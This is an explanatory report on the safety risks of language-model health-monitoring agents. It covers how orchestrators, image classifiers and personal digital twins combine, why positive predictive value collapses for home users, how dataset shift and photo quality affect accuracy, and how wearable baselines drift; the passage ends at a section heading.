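# Safety risks of language-model agents that monitor health using medical classifiers and personal digital twins

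## What these systems are made of and which ones exist

A health-monitoring agent is software that collects and interprets data about one person and advises that person. A large language model, called the orchestrator, plans the steps, calls other programs and writes the final advice. The programs it calls are known as modules, or tools. One module may compute a month's average heart rate, and another may search the medical literature. A module can also be a classifier, a model trained to give a label or score for one narrow question, such as whether a photo of a mole shows melanoma. Many designs add a health digital twin, a computer model of one person that changes as new data arrive.

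Most of these parts existed before they were combined. Now one part's output becomes another part's input, often with no doctor or nurse looking at the advice before the person gets it. If a classifier scores a photo wrongly, the error can become a wrong entry in the twin and, some weeks later, a wrong recommendation, without any human having looked at the photo.

### One monitoring cycle

*HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published account of the whole cycle. It describes an open-source platform that people run on their own computers. A watch records heart rate, blood oxygen, sleep, workouts and heart-rate variability (the small differences in timing between beats). It sends the readings in batches through the phone to a server, where an adapter converts each manufacturer's format into a common one and removes duplicates. The readings go into a single database for that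 person, which also holds the agent's memory, the user profile, past reports, scheduled tasks and monitoring rules.

Running a language model on every reading would cost too much, so the orchestrator runs only when something starts it. In HiMe, it starts when the user writes, a scheduled task comes due, or a trigger fires. A trigger is a statistical condition that takes little compute to check, such as a resting heart rate ten beats per minute above last month's average. The agent writes these conditions based on what the user wants monitored. An event that the triggers miss may never reach the language model.

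Liu and colleagues tested this by injecting artificial anomalies into recorded data, 47 for each language model, and comparing triggers with the same analysis run on a fixed schedule. With the small model Qwen3-8b, triggers found 89% of the anomalies and the schedule found 69%. With the larger Gemma-4-26b, triggers found 43% and the schedule found 57%. Triggers are meant to reduce the amount of text the models have to process, and they cut it by a factor of 49 to 121. The detection figures include only cases in which a trigger activated, so they probably overstate somewhat how well triggers detect anomalies.

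Once active, the orchestrator works in a loop called ReAct, for "reasoning and acting", which is usually credited to Yao and colleagues (2023). The model writes a short piece of reasoning about what information it needs, calls a module, receives the result as text, and reasons again using that result. For example, if a user sends a photo of a mole and asks whether to worry, the orchestrator might call a skin classifier, which returns 0.62 for melanoma. It might then query the twin for family history and earlier photos of the same spot, look up a guideline, and stop when it has enough for an answer. Because no fixed program sets the order of these steps, the agent can follow up an odd result, but two similar cases can also pass through different modules, and a false result early in the loop affects every later step.

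At the end of the loop, the orchestrator updates the stored record and sends output to the user. HiMe writes a report, a memory update or a new task to the database before replying, and it can also send alerts to the user's phone and watch without being asked. The next cycle reads from the same database, so it starts from the last cycle's conclusions.

Before a message goes out, a checking program compares each number in it with the database query behind it. This guards against invented figures but does not test how the orchestrator interprets correct ones. Liu and colleagues measured a wide gap between answering questions about figures and interpreting them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, correctly answered 94% of numerical questions about the recorded data. The models also wrote a summary from wearable data alone, which was scored against participants' own reports of fatigue, readiness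 and stress. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 14.6% on this task, and the best model scored 46%.

### What counts as a digital twin

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Agent-Orchestrated Digital Twins (AADT)*, define a medical digital twin as a computer model of one patient that keeps changing as new data come in. They write that most existing medical twins are static or update only passively, and call this the "synchronization gap". In practice, people use the term "digital twin" for three different things.

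- A synchronised twin keeps taking in data from a living patient and changes its state to match.
- An offline simulation is a model fitted to one person's past data, such as a heart model built from a scan, on which a doctor can try out a drug or an operation. It can be very detailed, and it starts to age on the day of the scan.
- A stored history is a dated record of what has happened to someone. It computes nothing by itself, and a language model does all the reasoning when a question comes in.

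A synchronised twin can take in a bad reading and carry the error forward, while an offline simulation can go out of date with no visible sign. A stored history fails mostly because data are missing. Two parts of a twin matter especially for monitoring. The patient profile stores facts, past results and inferences about the person. The personal baseline is the set of values normal for that person, against which the system compares new readings.

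Chen and colleagues' prototype, built for patients with rare genetic disorders, is synchronised but simulates nothing. It keeps genetic variants, symptoms and clinical reports in one file, which it reassembles whenever a component changes. The agent framework OpenClaw runs it on a local machine and activates on a schedule. The agent extracts symptoms from caregivers' messages. Once a month, it also checks ClinVar, a public archive of what genetic variants mean, for any of the patient's variants that have been reclassified from "uncertain significance" to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The language model only starts the right job and handles the conversation. Deterministic code does the extraction and the look-up, so the clinical result is the same whichever language model is in use. This cautious design protects the record from one source of invented facts, the language model.

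In one of the two cases, a boy's correct diagnosis, Angelman syndrome, ranks 327th among candidate diseases at birth. It rises to 4th by age two and 2nd by age three as caregivers report more symptoms. The prototype ran on a 2026 release of OpenClaw, so the years of follow-up must be a reconstruction. The case illustrates the mechanism, but it is still unknown whether live monitoring would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

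*LifeLong Digital Twin* (Jiang, Yates and colleagues, 2026) is a stored history in these terms, though its design allows for updates. Each event has a time, a category and content. Events from one day form a "Health State", and the states in order form the history that a language model receives as text. A day without events has no state, and the system does not estimate blood pressure between measurements. The design keeps forecasts separate from events so that a predicted disease is not recorded as one that has occurred. Jiang and colleagues tested the system on past data from UK Biobank, a large British research database, and did not connect it to a living person.

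HiMe uses the term "digital twin" more loosely than any of the other systems, for a pixel-art cat whose animations reflect the user's current health status. The database and editable user profile behind the cat are much closer to the term's usual meaning.

### Reading a module's score

Whatever the twin contains, the orchestrator depends on scores from its modules, and four measures describe how far it can rely on them.

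Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. If 100 people have the condition and the test flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. If it clears 950 of 1,000 people without the condition, its specificity is 95%.

Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and it depends on how common the condition is:

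PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If 10,000 people take the test above and 1% of them have the disease, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who are not, so only 15% of its positive results are correct. Among 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic where 20% have the disease, the same test gives 1,800 true positives and 400 false positives, so 82% of its positive results are correct. Moving a classifier from a clinic to the phones of mostly healthy people can therefore make most of its positive results wrong, even if its error rates for ill and healthy people stay the same.

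A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted condition is present. Of 100 photos that it scores at 0.30, about 30 should show disease. A classifier can rank photos correctly and still be badly calibrated, for example if only 5 of those 100 photos show disease. An orchestrator that reports the score as "a 30% chance" relies on the classifier being well calibrated, whether or not anyone has measured this.

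Monitoring makes false positives more likely because it runs many tests on the same person. If a healthy person takes 25 independent tests, each with 95% specificity, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72%. Jiang and colleagues found a similar effect in UK Biobank data when predicting which of 25 diseases doctors would first record in a person within five years. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the full framework raised sensitivity from 40% to 63% compared with the reference condition, but lowered positive predictive value from 65% to 56%. Among people with complete follow-up who developed none of the diseases, the share who received at least one false prediction rose from 65% to 87%. The combined score that Jiang and colleagues use as their main measure still rose, so a researcher ranking methods would count the framework as an improvement. But at these rates, a product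 that sent each prediction to its user as a warning would falsely alarm almost nine in ten users who stayed free of these diseases.

### Where the clinician stands

The harm from a false positive depends partly on who sees it first. In the strictest arrangement, a clinician approves each output before it reaches the patient. In a lighter one, a clinician reviews only selected cases, such as those the system marks as urgent or uncertain. This takes far less clinician time, but its safety depends on how the cases are selected. If the system selects them, an error it makes with high confidence can reach the patient without review. If no clinician is involved, only the person receiving the advice can catch an error.

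The AADT prototype alerts the clinical team and the patient at the same time when a gene variant is reclassified, so clinicians learn of the finding but do not screen it before the patient sees it. HiMe has no clinician in its cycle.

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, also gives users answers that no person has reviewed. Physicians did help shape the model's general behaviour: according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 of them gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times, including on how urgently the model should encourage people to see a clinician.

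### The consumer products

OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a waitlist on 7 January 2026. On 23 July, it opened the service on the web, iPhones and iPads to adults in the United States, including those on the free plan. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that users can connect Apple Health, records from US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the laboratory-testing company Function Health. ChatGPT then compares a new result with earlier ones or relates sleep to activity.

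OpenAI made a safety-relevant design change between the two launches. In January, health information stayed in a separate space. In early testing, more than 70% of users' health conversations happened outside that space. Since July, ChatGPT can use the connected data in any conversation with the user's permission. It asks each time by default, but users can turn these requests off. It keeps something closest to a stored history, with memories that form from conversations but not directly from the connected records. OpenAI warns that a medication may remain listed after someone has stopped taking it, and leaves it to the user to correct the record.

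In early November OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Health would come to Android, Mac and Dots, its proactive assistant, but Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) gave no release date. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the Android version was reaching US users by 27 November. It reads data from wearables such as Garmin, Oura and WHOOP through Google's Health Connect. The extension to Dots matters more for monitoring. ChatGPT Health had mostly answered questions until then, but Dots can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions unprompted, which is much closer to the cycle in HiMe. OpenAI still does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment, and it remains limited to the United States.

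Google Health, whose product page is dated 7 May (Google, 2026), replaced the Fitbit app. It gathers data from Fitbit trackers and Pixel Watches and includes an AI Health Coach. Version 5.12, which began rolling out on 6 November, changed how the app handles medical records, glucose, blood pressure and the coach (McNeal, 2026). Version 5.13 followed on 20 November. After using the app for two months, Bhatia (2026) complained that its AI remembers too much and gives users too little control over their data. Google has also studied a personal health agent in a research project.

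Two faults in Google's health software in November also showed how ordinary failures at the start of a cycle can be. *Google Health isn’t showing Fitbit users their daily vitals* (Davies, 2026) reported that heart-rate variability and skin temperature readings had vanished for some Fitbit users. According to *11+ Big Changes Arrive in New Google Health Update* (Kellen, 2026), the app also stopped sending some data to Apple Health for a small number of people after the clocks changed, a fault that version 5.13 fixes. An agent reading those people's data from Apple Health would have found a gap, with nothing in the readings to explain it. Kellen also describes a new profile setting that lets users who prefer not to state their sex choose whether the app calculates their metrics from studies of cisgender men or of cisgender women.

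Apple is the furthest behind in releasing its system. On 9 September, Apple (2026) announced a redesigned Health app and watches that read heart rate every five seconds (MacRumors, *iOS 27 Apple Health App Redesign*). The app's Insights tab offers an AI-written summary of recent data and personal guidance. Apple tested the app in the iOS 27.2 beta, removed it before that update shipped, and brought it back in the iOS 27.3 beta on 3 November (MacRumors, *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Back Apple's Redesigned Health App*, 2026). The new beta adds languages to the app "ahead of a wider release" (Levytam, *Apple Expands Redesigned Health App to More Languages in iOS 27.3 Beta*, 2026).

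### Which parts are in use

| System | Status | Data it takes in | What it keeps about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiMe | Open-source software, with a nine-person field study | Wearable readings, chat | Database and editable profile |
| LifeLong Digital Twin | Research framework, tested on past records | Medical history, genetic risk, laboratory and lung tests, exposures | Dated event history |
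| AADT | Prototype with two case studies | Caregiver messages, gene variants, clinical reports | One file, reassembled at each change |
| ChatGPT Health | In use by US adults; Android rollout from late November 2026 | Apple Health, Health Connect, medical records | Connected records, and memories from conversations |
| Google Health | In use; version 5.13 from 20 November 2026 | Fitbit and Pixel Watch data, medical records, glucose, blood pressure | Health data and the coach's memory |
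| Apple's redesigned Health app | In beta on 3 November 2026 | Apple Watch and iPhone data | Health app records |

Consumers already have continuous wearable data, connected medical records, a language model that interprets both, and advice that no clinician has checked. A synchronised twin that also tracks outside medical knowledge exists only as a prototype. Among published designs, only prototypes strictly separate recorded events from predictions.

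Existing systems match this report's subject least well in their use of image classifiers. None of the three research systems uses one. The imaging module in *LifeLong Digital Twin* takes findings from a written report, not from the scan itself. ChatGPT Health accepts photos, but OpenAI does not describe a separate disease classifier for analysing them. Apple's feature for rating the nutritional value of food does not sync its results to the Health app, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27*. No maker or reviewer describes any of the six systems as combining a dedicated image classifier with a synchronised twin and advice given without a clinician. Evidence about that combination must therefore come mostly from studies of its parts.

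HiMe comes closest to testing a whole cycle, though without images. Liu and colleagues tested language models in five-turn sessions that resembled a day's use, which included setting up a plan, remembering a preference and answering two questions that needed a correct number. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 98% of single turns but only 37% of complete sessions, and the best model on complete sessions reached 44%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that compound from turn to turn, but this can explain only part of it, because at 98% per turn, wrong answers could have caused at most about one session in eight to fail. Most of the failures must come from the strict score's other condition, that the orchestrator call exactly the sub-agents it needs. A user might never notice an unnecessary call, so 37% probably understates how often the sessions went well for the user.

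Nine people also used HiMe on their own devices for two months. They rated it between 4.00 and 4.67 out of 5 on five dimensions, highest for ease of use and lowest for how well the health plans fitted them. A few found that the plans adapted slowly when their routine changed. The participants were self-selected, and the ratings measure satisfaction, not whether anyone's health improved or whether HiMe missed something a doctor would have caught.

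## How image classifiers go wrong inside an agent

An image classifier returns a score, not a diagnosis. When the skin classifier in the earlier example returns 0.62 for melanoma, the orchestrator needs four more facts to give sound advice: the threshold above which the developers count a result as positive, how often photos with that score show melanoma, which patients the developers designed the classifier for, and whether this photo is good enough to score. The score includes none of these facts, but the orchestrator can still write "this is probably melanoma" without them, and the user cannot tell that anything is missing.

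Developers choose a threshold based on which errors they most want to avoid. A team that wants to miss almost no cancers may count every score above 0.2 as positive, while a team that wants to avoid needless biopsies may set the threshold at 0.8. A score of 0.62 would be positive for the first team and negative for the second. A classifier is also limited to the labels it was trained on. One trained only on moles and skin cancers has no label for eczema, so it divides its scores between moles and cancers whatever the photo shows.

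Even an agent designed for unreliable tools may receive little information about how to interpret their scores. *Mind the Tool Failures* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent for chest X-rays. The language model's instructions state that each tool "returns a score for the queried condition" and that tools may disagree, but give no thresholds or error rates.

### What a stated confidence is worth

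Some agents have no separate classifier and show the photo to the language model itself. The model can rate its confidence in a diagnosis, but that rating may not be calibrated. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared such ratings with dermatologists' diagnoses on 318 cases from SCIN, a public collection of skin photos that US internet users took and submitted. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each gave up to three diagnoses per case and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. At least one of three dermatologists had listed the same condition for 67% of the diagnoses that Gemini rated 5, and for 47% of those that GPT-4o-mini rated 5.

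Those percentages show overconfidence only if a 5 means certainty, which is how Dolphin and Knowles read the scale. They also found that, whatever a 5 means, the models' confidence in their first diagnosis hardly varied between cases. It averaged 4.1 to 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5, and its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence was between 0.05 and 0.18. A rule that sends people to a doctor when the model's confidence is low would therefore fail on the cases that dermatologists found hard. Dolphin and Knowles tested cheaper models, not the flagships, so this result may not hold for the strongest models.

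An agent can usually supplement the photo with text from the patient profile, which can help or hurt its diagnosis. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, used 5,811 cases in which hospital staff had asked a dermatologist for advice. From the photos alone, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis among its first three in 25% of cases, compared with 49% on SCIN. Adding the referring clinician's note raised the hospital figure to 39%. But among the cases GPT-4.1 had right from the photos, it was wrong after reading the note in about a third of those where the note suggested no diagnosis, and in 23% of those where it did. When Dolphin and Knowles added details such as age and symptoms, Claude agreed with the dermatologists more often and Gemini less often, though on only 78 cases.

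*SkinAgent AI* (Shahriar, Sayem and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both an image classifier and the agent built around it. The system was designed for skincare advice, not diagnosis. Its classifier sorts photos into acne, pores and wrinkles, and reached 99.84% accuracy on the developers' own images. On 240 test requests to the whole agent, the orchestrator identified what the user wanted in 80% of cases, called exactly the right tools in 63%, and completed the task by a strict standard in 47%. Buyers can therefore learn little about such a product from its classifier's accuracy, although the drop does not measure how errors build up, because the two tests used different material.

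### Dataset shift in six chest X-ray classifiers

A classifier can also fail when the images it is given differ from those it was trained on, a problem known as dataset shift. Gan and colleagues show how large the effect can be. CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, reached an accuracy of 0.81 on MIMIC-CXR, a large hospital collection. Its accuracy was only 0.49, slightly worse than a coin toss, on RSNA, a set of X-rays that radiologists labelled for pneumonia, so the MIMIC-CXR result would be a poor reason to choose it for the RSNA images.

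Most of the errors on RSNA appear to be false alarms. Gan and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. If the test covered pneumonia alone, the two scores imply that CheXagent caught more than 80% of the pneumonias but also flagged more than 60% of the X-rays without pneumonia. Answering "no" every time would have been right for about three-quarters of the images. This pattern suggests that CheXagent's threshold for reporting pneumonia no longer suits the X-rays it is reading. If its raw scores still rank the X-rays sensibly, a new threshold could correct some of the errors, but an orchestrator that receives only "pneumonia: yes" cannot apply one.

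Wrong labels can make a classifier look worse than it is, which may explain part of such a drop. ChestX-ray14 and NIH-Google both use X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. CheXagent scored 0.51 on the first, where software extracted the labels from written reports, and 0.75 on the second, where radiologists decided the labels. The two samples also differ in other ways.

**The six-tool design.** Gan and colleagues gave their agent CheXagent, two other specialised models called CheXzero and MedKLIP, and three versions of an older network, DenseNet-121, each trained on a different collection. Every tool got some cases right that the others got wrong. They define the value of choosing well as

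Δ = R_single − R_oracle

where R_single is the average error of the best single tool, used for every case, and R_oracle is the average error of an ideal policy that decides case by case how to use the tools. The gap cannot be negative, because the ideal policy could always fall back on the best single tool.

The ideal selector in their charts overstates how much a good agent could gain from more tools. It is given the correct answer and succeeds whenever any tool is right. Its accuracy keeps rising as they add tools, which they take as evidence of the potential gain. But on yes-or-no questions, six tools that answered at random would include at least one correct answer 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶), and no agent could tell which one to use.

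**The training method.** The orchestrator is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads images and text. For each question it makes 16 attempts, calls tools in up to four rounds, and ends each attempt with a probability that the disease is present. Training then reinforces the attempts that earn more than the group's average. The main component of the score is the Brier reward:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

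Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. When the disease is present, an answer of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99 and an answer of 0.4 gets 0.64. Over many cases, the orchestrator gets the highest reward when its stated probabilities match how often the disease occurs, so the reward encourages calibration as well as correct labels. The reward is zero if the orchestrator obtained no valid tool output.

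An override reward adds 0.1 when the orchestrator is right and most of the tools it called are wrong, and subtracts 0.1 when it is wrong and most of them are right. The score also includes a small bonus for a correctly formatted answer. Gan and colleagues also show the orchestrator more of the cases on which the tools disagreed. They sample most heavily where three tools are right and three are wrong, and least where all six are right or all six are wrong, since the orchestrator can't learn to choose between tools from those cases.

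Across six datasets, the trained agent reached an average accuracy of 0.822, compared with 0.776 for a majority vote of the tools and 0.747 for CheXzero, the best single tool. The agent's largest gain over voting came on CheXpert, one of the two datasets used for training. On the four datasets not used for training, the agent averaged 0.815 and voting averaged 0.779, a smaller but still useful difference. On one of those four, VinDr-CXR, the two were practically equal.

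Methods that relied on each tool's past record did worse. Picking the tool with the best record for each disease scored 0.492 on RSNA, the same as CheXagent. When Gan and colleagues limited their agent to one tool per case, its results nearly matched CheXagent's on all three datasets they checked, so it had probably learned to rely on the tool that did best in training. With three tools per case, it was almost as accurate as the full agent on those datasets. Using a few different tools therefore protects against shift better than using one with an excellent record.

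All of these tests are retrospective and use chest X-rays from hospitals and research collections. Gan and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but no measure of calibration, so we don't know whether the agent's final probabilities match observed frequencies. The agent also had to answer every question, whereas a health monitor could ask for another image or send the person to a doctor.

### A clinic's test used on everyone

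The fall in positive predictive value described earlier happens even without dataset shift in the images. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 1% of its users have cancer. Among 10,000 users, it flags 90 of the 100 with cancer and 990 of the 9,900 without. Its positive predictive value is 90 / 1,080, or 8.3%, so 11 of every 12 people it flags do not have cancer. If an orchestrator writes "this test is 90% accurate and your result is positive", the statement is true, but most readers will wrongly conclude that they probably have cancer.

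A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 9 for this classifier. Among users with a cancer prevalence of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of 8.3%. At a referral clinic where 20% of patients have cancer, they rise from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of 69%.

These error rates are close to published ones. The meta-analysis *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* pooled studies of skin AI and found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 85%. Specificity can be much lower for a tool meant for lesions that already worry a clinician, such as DermaSensor, which US regulators authorised in 2024 for primary-care doctors. DermaSensor analyses scattered light rather than a photo, but the same calculation applies. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, the device's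 main trial found a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7% to 32.5%. The table uses the higher specificity.

| Test | Positive predictive value at 20% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (90% / 90%) | 69% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Pooled skin AI (88% / 85%) | 59% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| DermaSensor (95.5% / 32.5%) | 26% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

A doctor who uses a device to check a mole that already looks suspicious may accept many false positives in return for few missed cancers. If 10,000 people used the same device at home and 1% of them had cancer, it would flag almost 6,800 people. A positive result would raise a person's chance of having cancer only from 1% to 1.4%.

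The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same outside the clinic, which is unlikely. Specificity might rise because an ordinary mole is easier to clear than one that has already worried a doctor, and sensitivity might fall because early cancers are often harder to spot than advanced ones. The developers would have to measure both again among the people who will use the product. Knowing the local prevalence helps an orchestrator correct for a difference in prevalence, but not for changes in sensitivity or specificity.

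### Skin photos taken at home

Many home users also send photos that a dermatologist would not want to judge. Three dermatologists reviewed 716 cases in SCIN's public release, and all three considered the images good enough to assess in only 318. Dolphin and Knowles used those 318 cases, so their results describe the better-quality photos that people submit.

People who know what to photograph can take good photos. In *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis*, 85% of the photos that 71 eczema patients had on their phones were of good quality, and 86% were useful. These patients already had a diagnosis, and most had taken the photos to show a doctor, so they knew more about what to photograph than someone using an app to check a new spot.

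An automatic quality check can help, but its threshold again reflects an assumption about what happens next. In *Beyond Blur*, Engel (2026) trained one on SCIN to measure how clearly the fine texture of the skin shows. He set it to accept at least 90% of usable cases because rejecting a good photo can keep a patient from care, while accepting a bad one mainly wastes a doctor's time. The check stopped 84% of unusable cases when the three dermatologists agreed about usability, but when they disagreed, it stopped only half of the cases the majority considered unusable. Almost half of all cases were disputed. In an agent without a clinician, the classifier scores a bad photo and the user gets the result, so the agent needs a stricter threshold, or at least a way to request a better picture.

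The diseases in the photos may matter more than photo quality. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a Google skin model on cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model's first three diagnoses included the right one in 74% of cases with clinicians' photos and 71% with patients' photos, a difference that chance could explain. Dermatologists scored 79% on the clinicians' photos and 87% on the patients'. The patients' cases were apparently easier, but the model did no better on them.

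The model's errors varied with the type of condition. When Rikhye and colleagues resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the model's development data, accuracy rose to 84% on clinicians' photos and 79% on patients'. Adjusting the model's scores for the new mix, without retraining, raised accuracy on the original cases by 4 and 8 points, respectively. This is encouraging for developers who know what diseases their users have. But these patients had already contacted a clinic, and the study excluded cases the dermatologists could not diagnose, so the study cannot show how the model would handle everything home users might send.

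A narrower classifier does much worse. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) trained a network on images of skin cancers and other growths, then tested how well its internal features could sort SCIN photos into seven broad groups, such as infections and inflammation. Balanced accuracy, which gives each group equal weight, was 0.62 on the familiar task and 0.21 on SCIN, where guessing would give 0.14. Missing labels cannot explain the failure, because they had fitted a new final step with the right ones. The network had kept little of the visual information that separates eczema from an infection. In *DermAI*, Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025) found a related failure when they applied models trained on public datasets to smartphone photos from routine consultations. Further training on local images improved the results.

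### Accuracy by skin tone

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. They compared three skin-tone groups on images from Stanford clinics and found accuracy gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 between the best and worst group, depending on the model. The lightest group did worst with one model and the darkest with another. But each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and with samples this small, chance alone would often produce a gap of about 0.10 between the best and worst of three groups. The study gives good evidence that unfamiliar diseases cause large errors, but little evidence on whether skin tone causes small or moderate ones.

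Consumer apps did poorly for every skin-tone group. Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, uploaded 102 photos from the same Stanford collection to ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) and three skin-diagnosis apps. On average, the apps named the right condition for 25.0% of photos of the lightest skin, 22.1% in the middle group and 18.4% of the darkest. With 34 photos per group, that trend could also be chance. The missed cancers are harder to dismiss, because average sensitivity was 47%, meaning the apps called more than half of the cancers benign. Three of the four misdiagnosed one photo of Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer, on dark skin as a harmless dark mark left by earlier inflammation, so an orchestrator that called those three would have found them in agreement.

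The photos came from clinics, and ChatGPT has since moved to much stronger models, so the figures do not describe how today's products perform at home. Rikhye and colleagues found no link between skin type and their model's errors, but only 63 of their cases involved the two darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. None of these studies is large enough to show that a home skin classifier works equally well on dark and light skin.

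### Eye photos

An image classifier can be tested under conditions very different from those of its intended use. *Early Detection of Visual Impairments at Home* (Massmann, Lichtenstein and López, 2025) reports 90% accuracy for a model that screens for eye problems using the red reflection of a phone's flash. An ophthalmologist took every photo in schools, with a nurse helping and the child one metre away in a half-dark room. Even under these conditions, only 2,403 of 5,982 eye images were usable. Massmann and colleagues warn that the model may do worse on photos taken under other conditions, which would include most photos that parents take at home.

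A Chinese trial did test people who photographed their own eyes. Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a system called CaptureTumor on clinic photographs, adapted it to phones, and offered it to the public through the messaging app WeChat. The campaign reached more than 256,000 people, of whom 13,243 opened the program and 614 completed the screening, according to The Ophthalmologist's *Smartphones Spot Ocular Malignancies* (2026). The review *Artificial Intelligence in Ocular Surface Oncology* reports that quality control left 535 participants for the image analysis. Sensitivity was 89.3% and specificity was 95.9%.

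This is the most direct evidence on home use, but it is weaker than those percentages suggest because laboratory examination confirmed only 20 cancers. Ophthalmology Times gives the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity as 86.7% to 91.9%. An interval that narrow would normally require about 500 people with the disease. If the test had found 18 of 20 cancers, the interval would be about 70% to 97%.

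The people who completed the screening were also a tiny, probably worried minority, and cancer may have been far more common among them than in the general public. If one user in 10,000 had such a cancer, the trial's error rates would give a positive predictive value of about 0.2%, or roughly 460 people flagged for each cancer found. The trial did not follow participants over the long term (AJMC, 2026), so it cannot show whether earlier detection saved anyone's sight or life.

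## How personal baselines drift and what monitoring then misses

A wearable monitor usually compares today's reading with the same person's earlier readings, whereas an image classifier compares a photo with photos of other people. The monitor's alarms therefore depend on the personal baseline as much as on the sensor, and either the baseline or the sensor can change while the person's health stays the same. The baseline can also shift with a developing illness. For example, if the illness gradually raises resting heart rate, the baseline can rise with it until the system treats the illness as normal.

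### From light on the wrist to a daily value

Most watches measure the pulse with light, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). An LED shines into the skin and a sensor records how much light comes back, which varies slightly as each heartbeat pushes blood through the wrist. Software finds the peaks in this signal and converts the time between them into a heart rate, so peaks 0.92 seconds apart give 65 beats per minute. It then has to select which of the day's readings count as rest.

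Manufacturers calculate resting heart rate in different ways and rarely publish the details. Fitbit produces one value a day, meant to match the heart rate of someone lying down just after waking. Quer, Gouda and colleagues (2020), in *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate*, analysed these values for 92,457 people. They kept only days with at least 20 hours of wear, because Fitbit's formula varies with whether the person wore the device during sleep. Alavi, Bogu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data*, calculated their own overnight value by averaging heart rates from periods without steps between midnight and 7 a.m. They filled a single missing night with the average of the nights on either side. A live system can fill a gap this way only a day late, because it has to wait for the second night.

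Movement shifts the sensor and the blood beneath it, and software can mistake the resulting signal for heartbeats. Movement can also distort an ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity. *From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight* reports that adding an accelerometer, which measures movement, cut the false positive rate of an ECG-based arrhythmia detector from 14.0% to 4.7%. Because a heart beats about 100,000 times a day, that still means about 4,700 false detections a day. The paper estimates that requiring five abnormal beats in a row would remove about 90% of them.

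Poor contact weakens the light signal even when the wearer is still. *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment* reports three false alarms of a stopped pulse in sedated, motionless hospital patients. In two of them, the green-light signal was weak while the red and infrared signals still showed a pulse. Combining several wavelengths of light might prevent some of these alarms, but three cases are very little evidence.

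Many people charge their watch at night, when its readings would be most useful. Illness can also cause gaps, because someone who feels awful may not bother to put the watch back on. *AI on the Pulse* (Gabrielli, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) monitored six elderly patients at home and filled gaps of up to five one-minute readings with data from a nearby stretch. Simple methods like this did better than more elaborate ones. But a filled value contains no information about the missing minutes, and later modules will treat it as a measurement unless the system labels it. One of the algorithms that Alavi and colleagues used restarts after a gap of more than 14 days, so a person who takes the watch off during a long illness could get a new baseline built from the weeks of recovery.

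Software updates can change the daily value even when the wearer and the watch hardware have not changed. *Guidelines for wrist-worn consumer wearable assessment of heart rate in biobehavioral research* warns that a firmware update may alter the manufacturer's heart-rate algorithm and that most studies do not report which firmware they used. *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior* notes that manufacturers often update their algorithms without telling anyone. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* recommends repeating validation studies frequently because each one describes only the version it tested.

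A new watch can have the same effect. *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes how a technology columnist connected ten years of readings to an early version of ChatGPT Health in January. It advised him to ask his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. When he had it chart the whole decade, he saw big swings each time he had bought a new watch, which ChatGPT had interpreted as changes in his health. This is one person's experience, but the same fault could affect any product that compares readings across years. Apple's new Longevity tab does so, and its "Health Age" can take resting heart rate into account. Apple is well placed to correct for such jumps because it makes both the watches and the software.

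A constant measurement error does little harm. If a watch always reads heart rate three beats per minute too high, the baseline is also three beats too high, so the difference between a new reading and the baseline is correct. When the error changes, that difference becomes wrong.

### Why compare people with themselves

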